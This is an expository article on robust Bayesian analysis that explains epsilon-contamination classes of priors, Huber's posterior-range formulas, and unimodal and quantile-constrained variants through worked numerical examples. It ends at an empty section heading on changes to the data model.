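# Epsilon-contamination and other neighborhoods of a prior in robust Bayesian analysis

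## Why use a set of priors instead of one

Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994), defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. These inputs include the model of how the data arise and the prior distribution, which describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The usual method is to replace the single prior with a set of priors close to it, repeat the calculation for each one, and report the lowest and highest answers.

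Most robust Bayesian work concerns the prior, though the prior is not always the largest source of error. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) acknowledges that imprecision in the data model typically matters more, but argues that model selection and hypothesis testing deal with it better. The prior is also the part of a Bayesian analysis that critics attack first.

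### Bayes' theorem in one example

A doctor believes that a patient has a 1% chance of having a disease. A test for the disease is positive in 95% of people who have it and 10% of people who do not. The patient tests positive. Ruggeri uses this example to introduce Bayes' theorem in the lecture slides *Bayesian Robustness*.

The 1% is the prior probability. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under each hypothesis, here 0.95 if the patient is ill and 0.10 if not. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the marginal likelihood, m, the overall probability of a positive test:

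m = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.1085

The posterior probability of disease is the part of that total that comes from illness, 0.0095 / 0.1085, or about 8.8%.

Now suppose the doctor can say only that the chance of disease before the test was between 0.5% and 2%. The same arithmetic gives a chance after the test of 4.6% at the low end and 16.2% at the high end. These differ by a factor of more than three, even though the test is the same.

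When the unknown is a number θ that can take any value on a line, the prior is a density π(θ) and an integral replaces the sum. With f(x | θ) for the likelihood of the data x,

m(x | π) = ∫ f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ, and π(θ | x) = f(x | θ) π(θ) / m(x | π).

The doctor had to supply one number. Here someone has to supply a whole curve.

### What an expert can supply

Elicitation is the process of getting a prior from a person. The methods Ruggeri lists include asking for the most likely value with upper and lower bounds, having the expert split the possible values into equally likely intervals, and offering bets and lotteries. These methods produce a few numbers. The analyst then typically picks a mathematically convenient distribution that agrees with the features the expert gave (Sivaganesan 1993, *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality*), so the rest of the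 distribution's shape is chosen for convenience.

An example that Berger published in 1985, and that Ruggeri reproduces, shows what this can cost. An analyst will observe one measurement X, which is normal with mean θ and variance 1. An expert says that the prior for θ is symmetric with a single peak, that its median is 0, and that its quartiles are −1 and 1, so that half the probability lies between those two values. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.19 fits this description. So does the Cauchy distribution with center 0 and scale 1, whose density is 1 / (π(1 + θ²)), with π here the ordinary constant. It also has a single hump, but its tails fall away far more slowly. The two priors lead to these posterior means for θ:

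| Observed x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | 0 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 3.09 | 6.87 |
| Cauchy prior | 0 | 0.52 | 1.27 | 4.09 | 9.80 |

Up to x = 2, the choice of prior hardly matters, since the answers differ by less than a fifth of the measurement's standard deviation. They differ by a full standard deviation at x = 4.5 and by almost three at x = 10.

Under the normal prior, the posterior mean is (2.19 / 3.19)x, which is 31% below x however large x becomes. Under the Cauchy prior, the posterior mean is roughly x − 2x/(1 + x²) when x is large. The correction shrinks toward zero as x grows, and is only 0.2 at x = 10. The posterior means behave differently because the priors have different tails, which none of the expert's statements described. The normal prior puts about 0.2% of its probability beyond ±4.5, compared with about 14% for the Cauchy.

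Berger's overview counts flat-tailed distributions among the inherently robust procedures, and one could prefer the Cauchy because it lets a very surprising measurement override the prior. But whether such a measurement should override the prior is a substantive question about θ that nobody asked the expert. Asking about the tails would distinguish these two curves, but infinitely many others would still fit every answer.

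### The class of priors and its posterior range

A robust Bayesian analysis uses all the prior distributions that the analyst considers compatible with what is known, instead of choosing one. This set is called a class of priors and is written Γ. Analysts often build it around the base prior π0, the distribution first elicited. Each prior in Γ gives its own posterior answer, and the interval from the lowest answer to the highest is the posterior range.

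If the quantity of interest is the probability that θ lies in some set C, each prior π in the class gives

P(C | x, π) = ∫_C f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ / ∫ f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ.

The lower posterior probability of C is the smallest posterior probability of C over all priors in Γ, and the upper posterior probability is the largest. Strictly, these are the infimum and supremum, since a class may approach an extreme without containing a prior that reaches it. The upper probability of C equals 1 minus the lower probability that C is false.

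A class of priors is one kind of "credal set". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this phrase, which comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, for a set of probability functions that together represent someone's state of belief. It compares the set to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinions. When the committee learns something new, each member updates separately by Bayes' theorem.

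Comparing results under a few priors, such as the normal and the Cauchy, is what Ruggeri calls informal sensitivity analysis. It can reveal a problem, but even if two priors give similar answers, a third may not. A posterior range over a whole class accounts for every prior in that class. If the range is narrow, the choice of prior within the class makes little difference. If it is wide, Ruggeri suggests collecting more data or narrowing the class. When neither is possible, an honest analysis reports the wide range.

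Shifting the prior in the desired direction is not enough to find the ends of the range. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) gives a small example. Two trials each succeed with the same unknown probability θ. The prior puts probability 0.8 on θ = 0.1, and 0.1 each on θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.9. The first trial fails. The marginal likelihood of a failure is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.75, so the posterior probabilities of the three values are 0.96, 0.027 and 0.013. The second trial then succeeds with probability 0.129.

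Moving the prior probability at θ = 0.8 up to θ = 0.9 lowers that chance to 0.122. A failure is half as likely at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.8, so after the observed failure the moved probability receives less posterior weight, and the weight on θ = 0.1 rises to 0.973. Because the prior appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem, the most extreme prior has to balance a favorable value of θ against a reasonable likelihood for the data.

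Lavine's motivation comes from Berger, who wrote that a statistical answer is good only if it roughly matches the posterior answer under any reasonable model and prior. Nobody can list the reasonable priors, so Lavine uses a class of priors as a surrogate, which should contain nearly all the plausible priors and almost none of the implausible ones. Lavine warns that the same class can give a narrow range of posterior answers for one data set and a wide range for another, so a range holds only for the data that produced it.

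### A short history

Sivaganesan credits the basic idea, that vague prior knowledge calls for a class of distributions, to I. J. Good, whose early work on it dates from the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* reports that writers usually credit Good with a "black box" model of belief, in which a person has a precise probability function in their head but can access it only through comparisons such as "X is more likely than Y". According to the appendix, this may not be quite what Good meant, since he may have regarded the function as a calculating device.

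Mathematical work on neighborhoods of a prior came later. In 1973 Peter Huber worked out the range a posterior probability can take when an arbitrary distribution may replace a fraction ε of the base prior. Ruggeri notes that Huber had already proposed such mixtures in classical statistics to model outliers. Lorraine DeRobertis and John Hartigan followed in 1981 with classes that put upper and lower bounds on the prior density.

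Berger's 1984 essay on the robust Bayesian viewpoint revived the subject and, in Sivaganesan's judgment, laid its foundation. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) then used Huber's kind of class, where ε is the amount of error the analyst thinks possible in the base prior. Much activity followed, including workshops in Milan in 1992 and in Rimini in May 1995. *Bayesian robustness* (1996), which Berger co-edited, contains the papers from Rimini. *Robust Bayesian Analysis*, edited by Rios Insua and Ruggeri (2000), brought the field's work together with the stated aim of overcoming the traditional objection that Bayesian conclusions depend on subjective inputs.

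A parallel line of work, closer to philosophy, developed around Levi's work and Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. It has had its own conference series since 1999. The calculations in the two traditions are much the same, but the interpretation of the set of priors differs.

### Two readings of a class

Pericchi, drawing on earlier work with Walley, describes two competing interpretations of a class of priors. Under the sensitivity-analysis interpretation, a sensible person could hold any prior in the class given the available information. The analyst starts from a reasonable base prior and looks for other reasonable priors near it. Under the collective interpretation, which Pericchi describes as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors", only the class as a whole has to make sense, especially its upper and lower probabilities.

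The choice of reading affects whether it is fair to object to a range because of the prior that produces its bound. Suppose the lowest posterior probability comes from a bizarre prior that concentrates probability on a single point chosen to fit the data. On the sensitivity reading, the range is too wide, and the analyst should remove that prior and compute the range again. Ruggeri takes this view and lists the class with completely arbitrary contaminations among the "useless" ones, however easy its range is to compute. A defender of the collective reading can reply that the strange prior is only a means of calculating a bound, and that nobody has to believe it.

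The collective reading also permits classes that look nothing like a neighborhood. Pericchi describes one for a person who knows almost nothing about where θ lies. It contains every double exponential distribution (two exponential curves back to back, with a sharp peak) that has a fixed standard deviation τ, wherever its peak is on the line. A member with its peak at a million is absurd as an opinion about an ordinary measurement, but the class as a whole is sensible because it favors no location.

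The logarithm of a double exponential density has a slope of at most √2/τ in size, so for a measurement x with variance 1, the posterior mean can differ from x by no more than √2/τ. With τ² = 2, the posterior mean therefore ranges from x − 1 to x + 1 across the class, a width of 2 for any x. A neighborhood of a base prior has a center, so data can be far from it. Pericchi points out that neighborhood models become more imprecise when the data and the prior information conflict, and that this cannot happen with an invariant class.

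Levi drew a related distinction between two reasons for using a set. A person may have a definite degree of belief that elicitation has failed to determine, or the evidence may not warrant any single number. The doctor who hesitates between 0.5% and 2% could be in either position. The posterior range is 4.6% to 16.2% in both cases, but it makes sense to keep questioning the doctor in the hope of shrinking that range to a point only in the first case.

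### The running example

A problem that Sivaganesan uses is simple enough to serve as a common test for different classes. The measurement X is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the base prior π0 is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The posterior is then normal with mean 2x/3 and variance 2/3. Its central 95% interval, which is also the shortest interval with that probability, runs 1.60 to either side of the mean:

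- for x = 1, from −0.93 to 2.27;
- for x = 3, from 0.40 to 3.60.

Under π0, X is normal with mean 0 and variance 3 before the measurement, so the marginal likelihood m(x | π0) is 0.195 at x = 1 and 0.051 at x = 3. A value at least as far from zero as 3 has a probability of about 8%, so x = 3 is a mild case of prior–data conflict, meaning data that were improbable under the base prior. The two posterior intervals still have exactly the same width. With a single normal prior, the reported uncertainty is no greater when the measurement conflicts with the prior than when it agrees.

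## Contamination by any distribution

The simplest neighborhood of a base prior is the one Huber studied in 1973. It contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq,

where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and q can be any probability distribution on the possible values of θ. An analyst who sets ε = 0.1 trusts the base prior with 90% of the probability and makes no claim about where the other 10% belongs. Berger and Berliner put this class, with "all possible contaminations", at the head of their list, before the versions that restrict the shape of q. Others call it the gross error model or, as Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, notes, the linear-vacuous mixture. "Vacuous" refers to q, which carries no information because it may be anything.

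The prior probability of an event A is lowest when q puts nothing in A and highest when q puts everything there. So for every prior in the class,

(1 − ε)π0(A) ≤ π(A) ≤ (1 − ε)π0(A) + ε.

The empty set and the whole space are exceptions, since every q gives them probabilities 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, an event with base probability 0.5 can have any probability from 0.45 to 0.55, and one with base probability 0.9 can have any from 0.81 to 0.91. A single value of θ, which has probability zero under a smooth base prior, can have any probability up to 0.1. Most of the unusual behavior of this class comes from allowing single values to have positive probability.

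These bounds also define the class. If a distribution π gives every event at least (1 − ε) times its probability under π0, then π − (1 − ε)π0 is a nonnegative measure with total mass ε. Dividing it by ε gives a valid contaminating distribution q, so π belongs to the class. Buja states that the upper probabilities of events also completely determine each neighborhood in a larger family of Huber's, which includes total variation neighborhoods.

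### The posterior is also a mixture

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood f(x | θ) gives two pieces, (1 − ε)f·π0 and ε·f·q. Their totals over all θ are (1 − ε)m(x | π0) and εm(x | q), where m(x | q) is the marginal likelihood that q alone would have given the data. Dividing by the sum of the totals gives the posterior:

π(· | x) = (1 − ε_x) π0(· | x) + ε_x q(· | x), with ε_x = εm(x | q) / [(1 − ε)m(x | π0) + εm(x | q)].

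This is the form that Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, use. Each component updates separately by Bayes' theorem, and the share of the contamination changes from ε to ε_x. The change is easier to see in odds:

ε_x / (1 − ε_x) = [ε / (1 − ε)] × [m(x | q) / m(x | π0)].

If the data are five times as probable under q as under the base prior, the odds on the contamination rise fivefold. If they are much less probable under q, q's weight in the posterior shrinks, and the posterior stays close to the base posterior however much q differs from the base prior.

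The example of the doctor's patient shows this with an unknown that has only two possible values. Let ε = 0.1 and let q put all its probability on disease. The positive test then has probability 0.95 under q, almost nine times its probability of 0.1085 under the base prior. After the positive test, the contamination's share rises from 10% to 49%, and the posterior probability of disease is 53.8%, compared with 8.8% under the base prior. If q instead puts all its probability on health, the positive test has probability 0.10 under q, the contamination's share falls to 9.3%, and the posterior probability of disease is 7.9%.

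### Why the extreme priors use a single point

In the doctor's case, those two choices of q give the ends of the posterior range. A q that splits its probability equally between disease and health gives a posterior probability of 37.3%, which must lie between those ends for a reason that applies to any θ.

Any q is an average of distributions that each sit on a single value of θ, so the prior built from q is an average of priors built from single points. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the class this way for an unknown with finitely many values, as the set of all averages of priors that add mass ε on one value to (1 − ε)π0. After the data arrive, the posterior probability of an event under the averaged prior is still an average of the posterior probabilities under the single-point priors, but each weight is now scaled in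 proportion to that prior's marginal likelihood. An average cannot exceed its largest term or fall below its smallest, so spreading q over several values cannot move the posterior probability outside the range given by the single-point priors.

Finding an extreme prior thus reduces to finding one number, the location of the lump. For the probability of a set C, that location depends only on the likelihood. The posterior probability of C is highest when the lump is at the point inside C with the highest likelihood, and lowest when it is at the point outside C with the highest likelihood. In each case, this choice gives the lump as much posterior weight as possible.

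### Deriving Huber's range

Let m be the marginal likelihood under π0 and P0 the base posterior probability of C. Split the marginal likelihood of q into the part a from values of θ inside C and the part b from values outside:

a = ∫_C f(x | θ) q(dθ), b = ∫_(outside C) f(x | θ) q(dθ).

The posterior probability of C under the contaminated prior is then

P(C | x, π) = [(1 − ε)mP0 + εa] / [(1 − ε)m + εa + εb].

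For the upper end, notice that b appears only in the denominator. Any probability q puts outside C lowers the answer, so q should lie wholly inside C and b should be zero. The expression then equals

1 − (1 − ε)m(1 − P0) / [(1 − ε)m + εa],

which increases with a. Since a is now an average of the likelihood over C, it cannot exceed the supremum of f over C, and a lump at or near the best-fitting point of C brings it as close to that value as one likes. This gives the upper posterior probability:

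upper = [(1 − ε)mP0 + ε sup_C f] / [(1 − ε)m + ε sup_C f].

The lower end needs the opposite choices. Probability inside C now does harm, so a = 0, and b should be as large as possible:

lower = (1 − ε)mP0 / [(1 − ε)m + ε sup_(outside C) f].

These are Huber's formulas, and Al-Labadi and Evans prove them by essentially the same steps. The formulas use only m, P0 and two maxima of the likelihood, so finding a range over infinitely many priors takes hardly more computation than the base analysis.

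Not every class of priors has such a simple answer. *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) derives a general upper bound on the posterior probability of an event. Under technical conditions, the bound is exact only when the upper prior probabilities are "2-alternating", meaning that for any events A and B, the upper probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" never add up to more than those of A and B. The contamination class satisfies this condition. If A and B overlap, the two sums are equal, and if they do not, the sum for A and B separately is larger by ε. In this class, a lump inside C maximizes the contribution from C and minimizes the contribution from outside at the same time.

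They do compete when the aim is to bound other posterior quantities. To raise the posterior mean of θ, the lump should sit at a large value of θ, but if the value is too large, its low likelihood leaves the lump with little posterior weight. Lavine's two-trial example showed the same trade-off. In the running example with x = 3 and ε = 0.1, the base posterior mean is 2. The highest mean over the class is about 2.69, with the lump at θ = 3.86, well above the measurement. The lowest is about 1.88, with the lump at θ = 1.29.

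### The two running cases

In Sivaganesan's example, again with ε = 0.1, let C be the 95% interval of the base posterior, from −0.93 to 2.27 when x = 1 and from 0.40 to 3.60 when x = 3. Huber's formulas give the following:

| | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood m under π0 | 0.195 | 0.051 |
| Highest likelihood inside C | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Highest likelihood outside C | 0.179 | 0.333 |
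| Lower posterior probability of C | 0.862 | 0.552 |
| Upper posterior probability of C | 0.959 | 0.973 |

The likelihood peaks at θ = x, which lies inside C in both cases, so the upper end always uses a lump exactly at the measurement. For the lower end, the lump sits just beyond the nearer edge of the interval, at 2.27 or 3.60. At x = 3 the arithmetic is

lower = 0.9 × 0.0514 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.0514 + 0.1 × 0.333) = 0.552.

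At x = 1, the interval has at least an 86% chance of containing θ, whatever distribution the doubtful tenth of the prior has. This is weaker than 95% but still useful. At x = 3, the same kind of interval can have little more than a 50% chance of containing θ, even under a prior that keeps nine tenths of the base prior. The upper bound changes little in either case, because the base probability of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05.

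### Prior–data conflict

The lower probability falls between x = 1 and x = 3 for two reasons. The marginal likelihood under the base prior drops by a factor of 3.8, so the same lump carries more weight relative to that prior. The base prior also pulls the interval further toward zero, which leaves the measurement 0.60 from the upper edge instead of 1.27 and almost doubles the likelihood just outside the interval. The first change alone would reduce the lower probability from 0.862 to 0.685, the second alone would reduce it to 0.798, and together they reduce it to 0.552.

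In every problem of this kind, the largest possible value of m(x | q) / m(x | π0) in the odds formula is the peak of the likelihood divided by m(x | π0). For the running example it equals √3 · exp(x²/6), which is 2.0 at x = 1, 7.8 at x = 3 and 112 at x = 5. A lump at the measurement with 10% of the prior probability therefore receives 19% of the posterior probability at x = 1, 46% at x = 3 and 93% at x = 5.

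The base prior gives only about a 0.4% chance of a measurement at least as far from zero as x = 5. For this measurement, the base 95% interval runs from 1.73 to 4.93, which excludes the measurement itself. The interval's posterior probability ranges from 0.07 to 0.996 over the class, so the conclusion depends largely on which prior in the class is used.

Al-Labadi and Evans demonstrate the same effect with simulated data. They first draw 20 measurements with variance 1 and use a normal base prior with mean 0.5 and variance 1. When the sample mean is 0.26, in good agreement with the prior, the ratio of the peak of the likelihood to the marginal likelihood is 4.7. When the sample mean is 4.09, the ratio is about 2,097. Their second example uses 20 yes-or-no trials and a base prior centered on a success rate of 0.2. Three successes give a ratio of 1.4, and 17 successes give 46,396. With ε =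 0.1, a lump at the best-fitting success rate would have 14% of the posterior probability in the first case and more than 99.9% in the second. Precise data raise the ratio as well as conflict with the prior does, and most of the 4.7 in the first example comes from the sample size.

The marginal likelihood matters in the same way for changes of prior in general. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors, where Z is the marginal likelihood with the likelihood scaled to be at most 1. If the likelihood's peak is scaled to 1, then 1/Z is the ratio above, and the bound is almost four times as large at x = 3 as at x = 1. This bound may not be attained, whereas priors in the contamination class reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the ends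 of Huber's range.

The range of the posterior mean also widens when the data conflict with the base prior. Ruggeri reproduces a table for a normal base prior with mean 0 and variance 1, again with ε = 0.1. The range is about half a unit wide at x = 2 and about six units wide at x = 6, where its upper end is more than two units above the measurement.

Some widening is desirable, because a measurement that was improbable under the base prior is a reason to doubt that prior. It is harder to judge how much widening is reasonable, because the amount here depends on point masses whose locations are chosen using the measurement.

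### The objection to point masses

The prior that produces the lower end at x = 3 puts a tenth of its probability on exactly θ = 3.60, a value nobody could have singled out before seeing x. Ruggeri calls the class useless because it includes priors like this one, which Lavine's requirement would exclude.

The lumps also move when the data change. The prior that produces the lower end at x = 3 has its lump at 3.60 and gives the interval a probability of 0.552. When x = 1, the same prior gives the corresponding interval 0.943, very near the base value. The prior that produces the lower end at x = 1 has its lump at 2.27, and when x = 3 it gives the interval 0.970, above the base value. No single prior in the class attains both lower ends. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, link the instability they find in Bayesian answers to this practice of computing the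 worst prior for the observed data, and ask whether an analysis outside that framework could be robust.

The usual defense of allowing every q is that the resulting range is a bound that holds without any argument about which shapes of q are sensible. Suppose a decision requires only that the interval at x = 1 have a probability of at least 0.8. Huber's lower end is 0.862, so the decision stands for every q. Requiring q to be smooth or have a single peak can only narrow the range, so the analyst does not have to decide whether those restrictions are justified.

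A narrow range is conclusive, but a wide one does not show that reasonable priors disagree. Suppose the decision had required a probability of 80% at x = 3. The lower end of the range, 0.552, would fall short, but reasonable priors might all give probabilities above 0.8, with only the lumps falling below. The analyst would then have to make an assumption about the shape of q and compute the range again. The unrestricted class is still a good first check because its range is easy to compute.

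Walley has a different use for the class, one in which the point masses are essential. Walley does not assume that any prior in the class is plausible, and wants inferences whose error rates hold whatever the true value of θ is. Because q may sit on any single value θ, the upper posterior probability of that value is at least

εf(x | θ) / [(1 − ε)m + εf(x | θ)].

The upper posterior probability of θ can be δ or less only if f(x | θ) is at most m multiplied by [(1 − ε)/ε] × [δ/(1 − δ)]. Summing f(x | θ) over all data sets for which this happens gives the chance of such data when θ is the true value. Since m sums to 1 over all possible data, that chance is at most [(1 − ε)/ε] × [δ/(1 − δ)]. With ε = 10/19, slightly more than one half, this bound is no greater than δ for any δ up to 0.1. An analyst who rejects a value of θ whenever its upper posterior probability is 5% or less will then reject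 the true value at most 5% of the time, for any base prior and any model of the data that meets mild regularity conditions.

The first step of that proof fails if q must have a smooth density, because a single value of θ then has an upper probability of zero. Walley's guarantee comes from the priors that critics want to remove, but it weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the posterior. With ε = 10/19, the lower posterior probability of the base 95% interval is only 0.47 even at x = 1, where prior and data agree well.

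## Contaminations restricted in shape or by quantiles

An analyst who wants to exclude the point masses has to say what the contamination q should look like instead. The usual requirement is that something be unimodal, meaning that its density rises to one peak, the mode, and falls away on both sides. There are three common versions:

- q is unimodal and symmetric about the mode of the base prior;
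- q is unimodal with the same mode as the base prior, but may lean to one side;
- the whole prior, (1 − ε)π0 + εq, is unimodal with the same mode as the base prior.

Berger and Berliner studied the first and the third. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives the ranges of the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the posterior probability of a set when q is unimodal, with and without requiring q to be symmetric.

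The position of the peak matters as much as the shape. A very narrow spike is unimodal, so if q could peak anywhere, it could come arbitrarily close to any point mass, and requiring unimodality would change nothing.

The third version allows the most priors. If π0 and q both decrease away from the same peak, so does any mixture of them. It also allows q to have a hump elsewhere, provided that (1 − ε)π0 falls steeply enough there that adding εq does not create a second peak.

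### From one point to one block

If we cut the area under the density of a symmetric, unimodal q into thin horizontal slices, each slice is a flat block centered on the mode θ0, wide near the bottom and narrow near the top. Each block represents a uniform distribution, so q is an average of uniform distributions on intervals (θ0 − z, θ0 + z) with different half-widths z.

The averaging argument for point masses therefore also works for blocks, and the search over all symmetric, unimodal distributions reduces to a search over one number, z. In the arithmetic, only the likelihood at a point changes, and it is replaced by the average of the likelihood over the block. If q need not be symmetric, each block runs from θ0 to an endpoint above or below it, and the search is still over one number.

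When the restriction applies to the whole prior, q can no longer be any average of blocks, because the shapes it can take depend on the slope of (1 − ε)π0. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, solved this case for a likelihood with a single peak. The prior that gives an interval its highest posterior probability equals (1 − ε)π0 everywhere except on one stretch, where it is flat. The contamination adds an area of exactly ε there, so the stretch's starting point fixes its length, and there is one number to find, as before. The prior that gives the lowest probability may need two flat stretches, one on each side of the prior's peak. These have four endpoints and one condition on their total added area, which leaves three numbers to find.

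Sivaganesan also caps the height of the prior at its mode, to prevent all of the contamination from concentrating there. In the paper's examples, the choice of cap had little or no effect.

### What the shape assumption buys

For the running example with ε = 0.1, Sivaganesan reports that the base 95% interval has a posterior probability between 0.945 and 0.951 at x = 1, and between 0.861 and 0.963 at x = 3. Both ranges are too narrow. According to the paper, the prior that gives the upper end at x = 1 has its terrace from 0 to 1.81. The average likelihood under that contamination is 0.356, so the posterior probability of the interval is

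(0.9 × 0.195 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.356) / (0.9 × 0.195 + 0.1 × 0.356) = 0.958,

which is already above 0.951. The likely cause is a slip in the printed formula, which divides the base prior's term by ε but not the contamination's term, and so gives the contamination a tenth of its proper weight. Used as printed, the formula does give 0.951. It does not reproduce the figures for x = 3, which must contain some other error as well.

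Direct calculation gives these ranges for the posterior probability of the interval:

| Allowed contamination | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any q | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.552 to 0.973 |
| Whole prior unimodal, mode 0 | 0.914 to 0.959 | 0.789 to 0.972 |
| q unimodal, mode 0 | 0.942 to 0.958 | 0.887 to 0.964 |
| q symmetric and unimodal, mode 0 | 0.944 to 0.956 | 0.913 to 0.958 |

Almost all of the gain is at the lower end. Huber's worst prior at x = 3 has a point mass just outside the interval, at 3.60. A prior with a single peak at 0 cannot have one there, because its density just beyond 3.60 can be no higher than its density anywhere between 0 and 3.60. The worst prior of this kind has a density that is flat from about 2.50 to 5.03. Much of that flat stretch lies inside the interval and adds to the interval's probability.

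The choice among the three restrictions can change a practical decision. Suppose again that a decision at x = 3 requires a probability of at least 80%. Requiring the whole prior to be unimodal raises the lower end from 0.552 to 0.789, just below the threshold. Requiring q itself to be unimodal raises it to 0.887, well above the threshold. With Sivaganesan's printed figure of 0.861, the weaker restriction would also have met the requirement.

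An expert can probably say whether small values of θ are more plausible than large ones, which is a statement about the whole prior. A statement about q alone seems much harder to justify, because q describes the part of the prior that the analyst got wrong. The narrower ranges therefore depend on an assumption that is harder to elicit.

None of the restrictions removes the effect of prior–data conflict. When the whole prior must be unimodal, the range is about four times as wide at x = 3 as at x = 1, nearly the same ratio as when any q is allowed.

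Some questions are much less sensitive to the prior. Sivaganesan uses Berger's example of a child taking an intelligence test. The score is normal with mean θ, the child's true level, and standard deviation 10. The base prior for θ is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. If ε = 0.1 and the whole prior must be unimodal with median 100, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 100 is between 0.89 and 0.91 for a score of 115, and between 0.98 and 0.99 for a score of 125.

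Huber's formulas for any q give ranges of 0.82 to 0.92 and 0.96 to 0.99, so even point masses have a limited effect here. The boundary in the intelligence test stays at 100, whereas the edge of the interval in the running example moved with the data and could lie close to the measurement. Any contamination below 100 fits a high score poorly, and the fit worsens as the score rises.

### Fixing quantiles instead of a shape

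The restrictions so far limit departures from a complete base prior. For a quantile class, the expert instead divides the line into intervals and gives each one a probability. The class contains every prior that agrees with those probabilities, so it needs no base prior or ε.

James Berger and Anthony O'Hagan studied such a class in 1988, and Ruggeri reproduces their results. The measurement is x = 1.5, with variance 1. They took the probabilities of six intervals from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, then allowed every prior that has those six probabilities. The table gives the posterior range of each interval, first with only the probabilities fixed and then with the prior also unimodal:

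| Interval | Prior probability | Posterior, normal prior | Probabilities fixed | Also unimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −2 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 0.0002 |
| −2 to −1 | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.001 to 0.029 | 0.006 to 0.011 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.26 | 0.103 | 0.024 to 0.272 | 0.095 to 0.166 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.390 | 0.208 to 0.600 | 0.322 to 0.447 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.16 | 0.390 | 0.265 to 0.625 | 0.353 to 0.473 |
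| above 2 | 0.08 | 0.110 | 0 to 0.229 | 0 to 0.156 |

The ranges with only the probabilities fixed are easy to check, because the extreme prior puts one lump in each interval. To make the interval from 0 to 1 as probable as possible, put its 26% at θ = 1, where the likelihood is 0.352. Every other interval's share goes to the point in that interval with the lowest likelihood. The interval from 1 to 2 still contributes 0.16 × 0.352 = 0.056, since the measurement lies in its middle and even its endpoints fit well. The interval from −1 to 0 contributes 0.005, and the rest almost nothing. The posterior probability is then

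0.26 × 0.352 / (0.26 × 0.352 + 0.056 + 0.005) = 0.600.

Six probabilities describe a prior in fair detail but still leave a range of 0.208 to 0.600. Also requiring the prior to have a single peak narrows the range to 0.322 to 0.447, about a third of the width, because the probability in each interval can no longer collect at one end.

Above 2, however, the lower end stays at zero even when the prior must have a single peak. The expert said that θ has an 8% chance of exceeding 2, but not by how much. A unimodal prior can therefore spread nearly all of that 8% thinly over values so large that the measurement rules them out. Raising the lower end would require a further question about the tail rather than more intervals near the center.

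### Fixed quantiles within a contamination class

Elías Moreno and Juan Antonio Cano combined the two approaches in 1991. The prior is again (1 − ε)π0 + εq, but q must give each interval Ci of a partition the same probability αi that π0 gives it. The contamination may rearrange probability inside an interval but cannot move it from one interval to another. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, give the resulting formulas, here for the upper posterior probability of a set A:

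upper = [(1 − ε)mP0 + εS] / [(1 − ε)m + εS + εT].

As in Huber's formula, m is the marginal likelihood under π0 and P0 is the base posterior probability of A. S is the sum, over the intervals that overlap A, of αi times the highest likelihood in the overlap. T is the sum, over the intervals wholly outside A, of αi times the lowest likelihood in the interval. With a single interval covering the whole line, T is zero and the formula reduces to Huber's.

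In their example, the base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, ε is 0.2, and the question is whether θ is below zero. The partition uses the quartiles of the base prior, −0.954 and 0.954. If the measurement is x = 0, the base answer is 0.5 by symmetry. Three classes give very different ranges around it:

- with the quartiles alone and no base prior, from 0 to 1;
- with ε = 0.2 and any q, from 0.35 to 0.65;
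- with ε = 0.2 and the quartiles of q fixed, from 0.39 to 0.61.

The quartiles alone don't help answer this question, because the middle half of the probability could all lie just below zero while the upper quarter lies too far out to matter. Most of the precision comes from assigning 80% of the probability to the base prior. Sivaganesan (1991), in *Sensitivity of some posterior summaries when the prior is unimodal*, examined the same issue with the added requirement of a single peak. The paper measures what a base prior contributes by comparing priors that have specified quantiles to contaminations under the same constraints.

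Fixing the quantiles also lets the analyst find which part of the prior makes the range wide. Moreno and colleagues contaminated one interval at a time. At x = 0, the middle interval alone produces a range 0.17 wide, and each outer interval alone produces one only 0.03 wide. Splitting the outer intervals more finely therefore cannot bring the full range below 0.17. One more question to the expert, which splits the middle interval at zero with a quarter of the probability on each side, reduces the full range to 0.087.

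Their paper also lets ε differ between intervals, so that an analyst can doubt the tails more than the center.

### When the data model changes too

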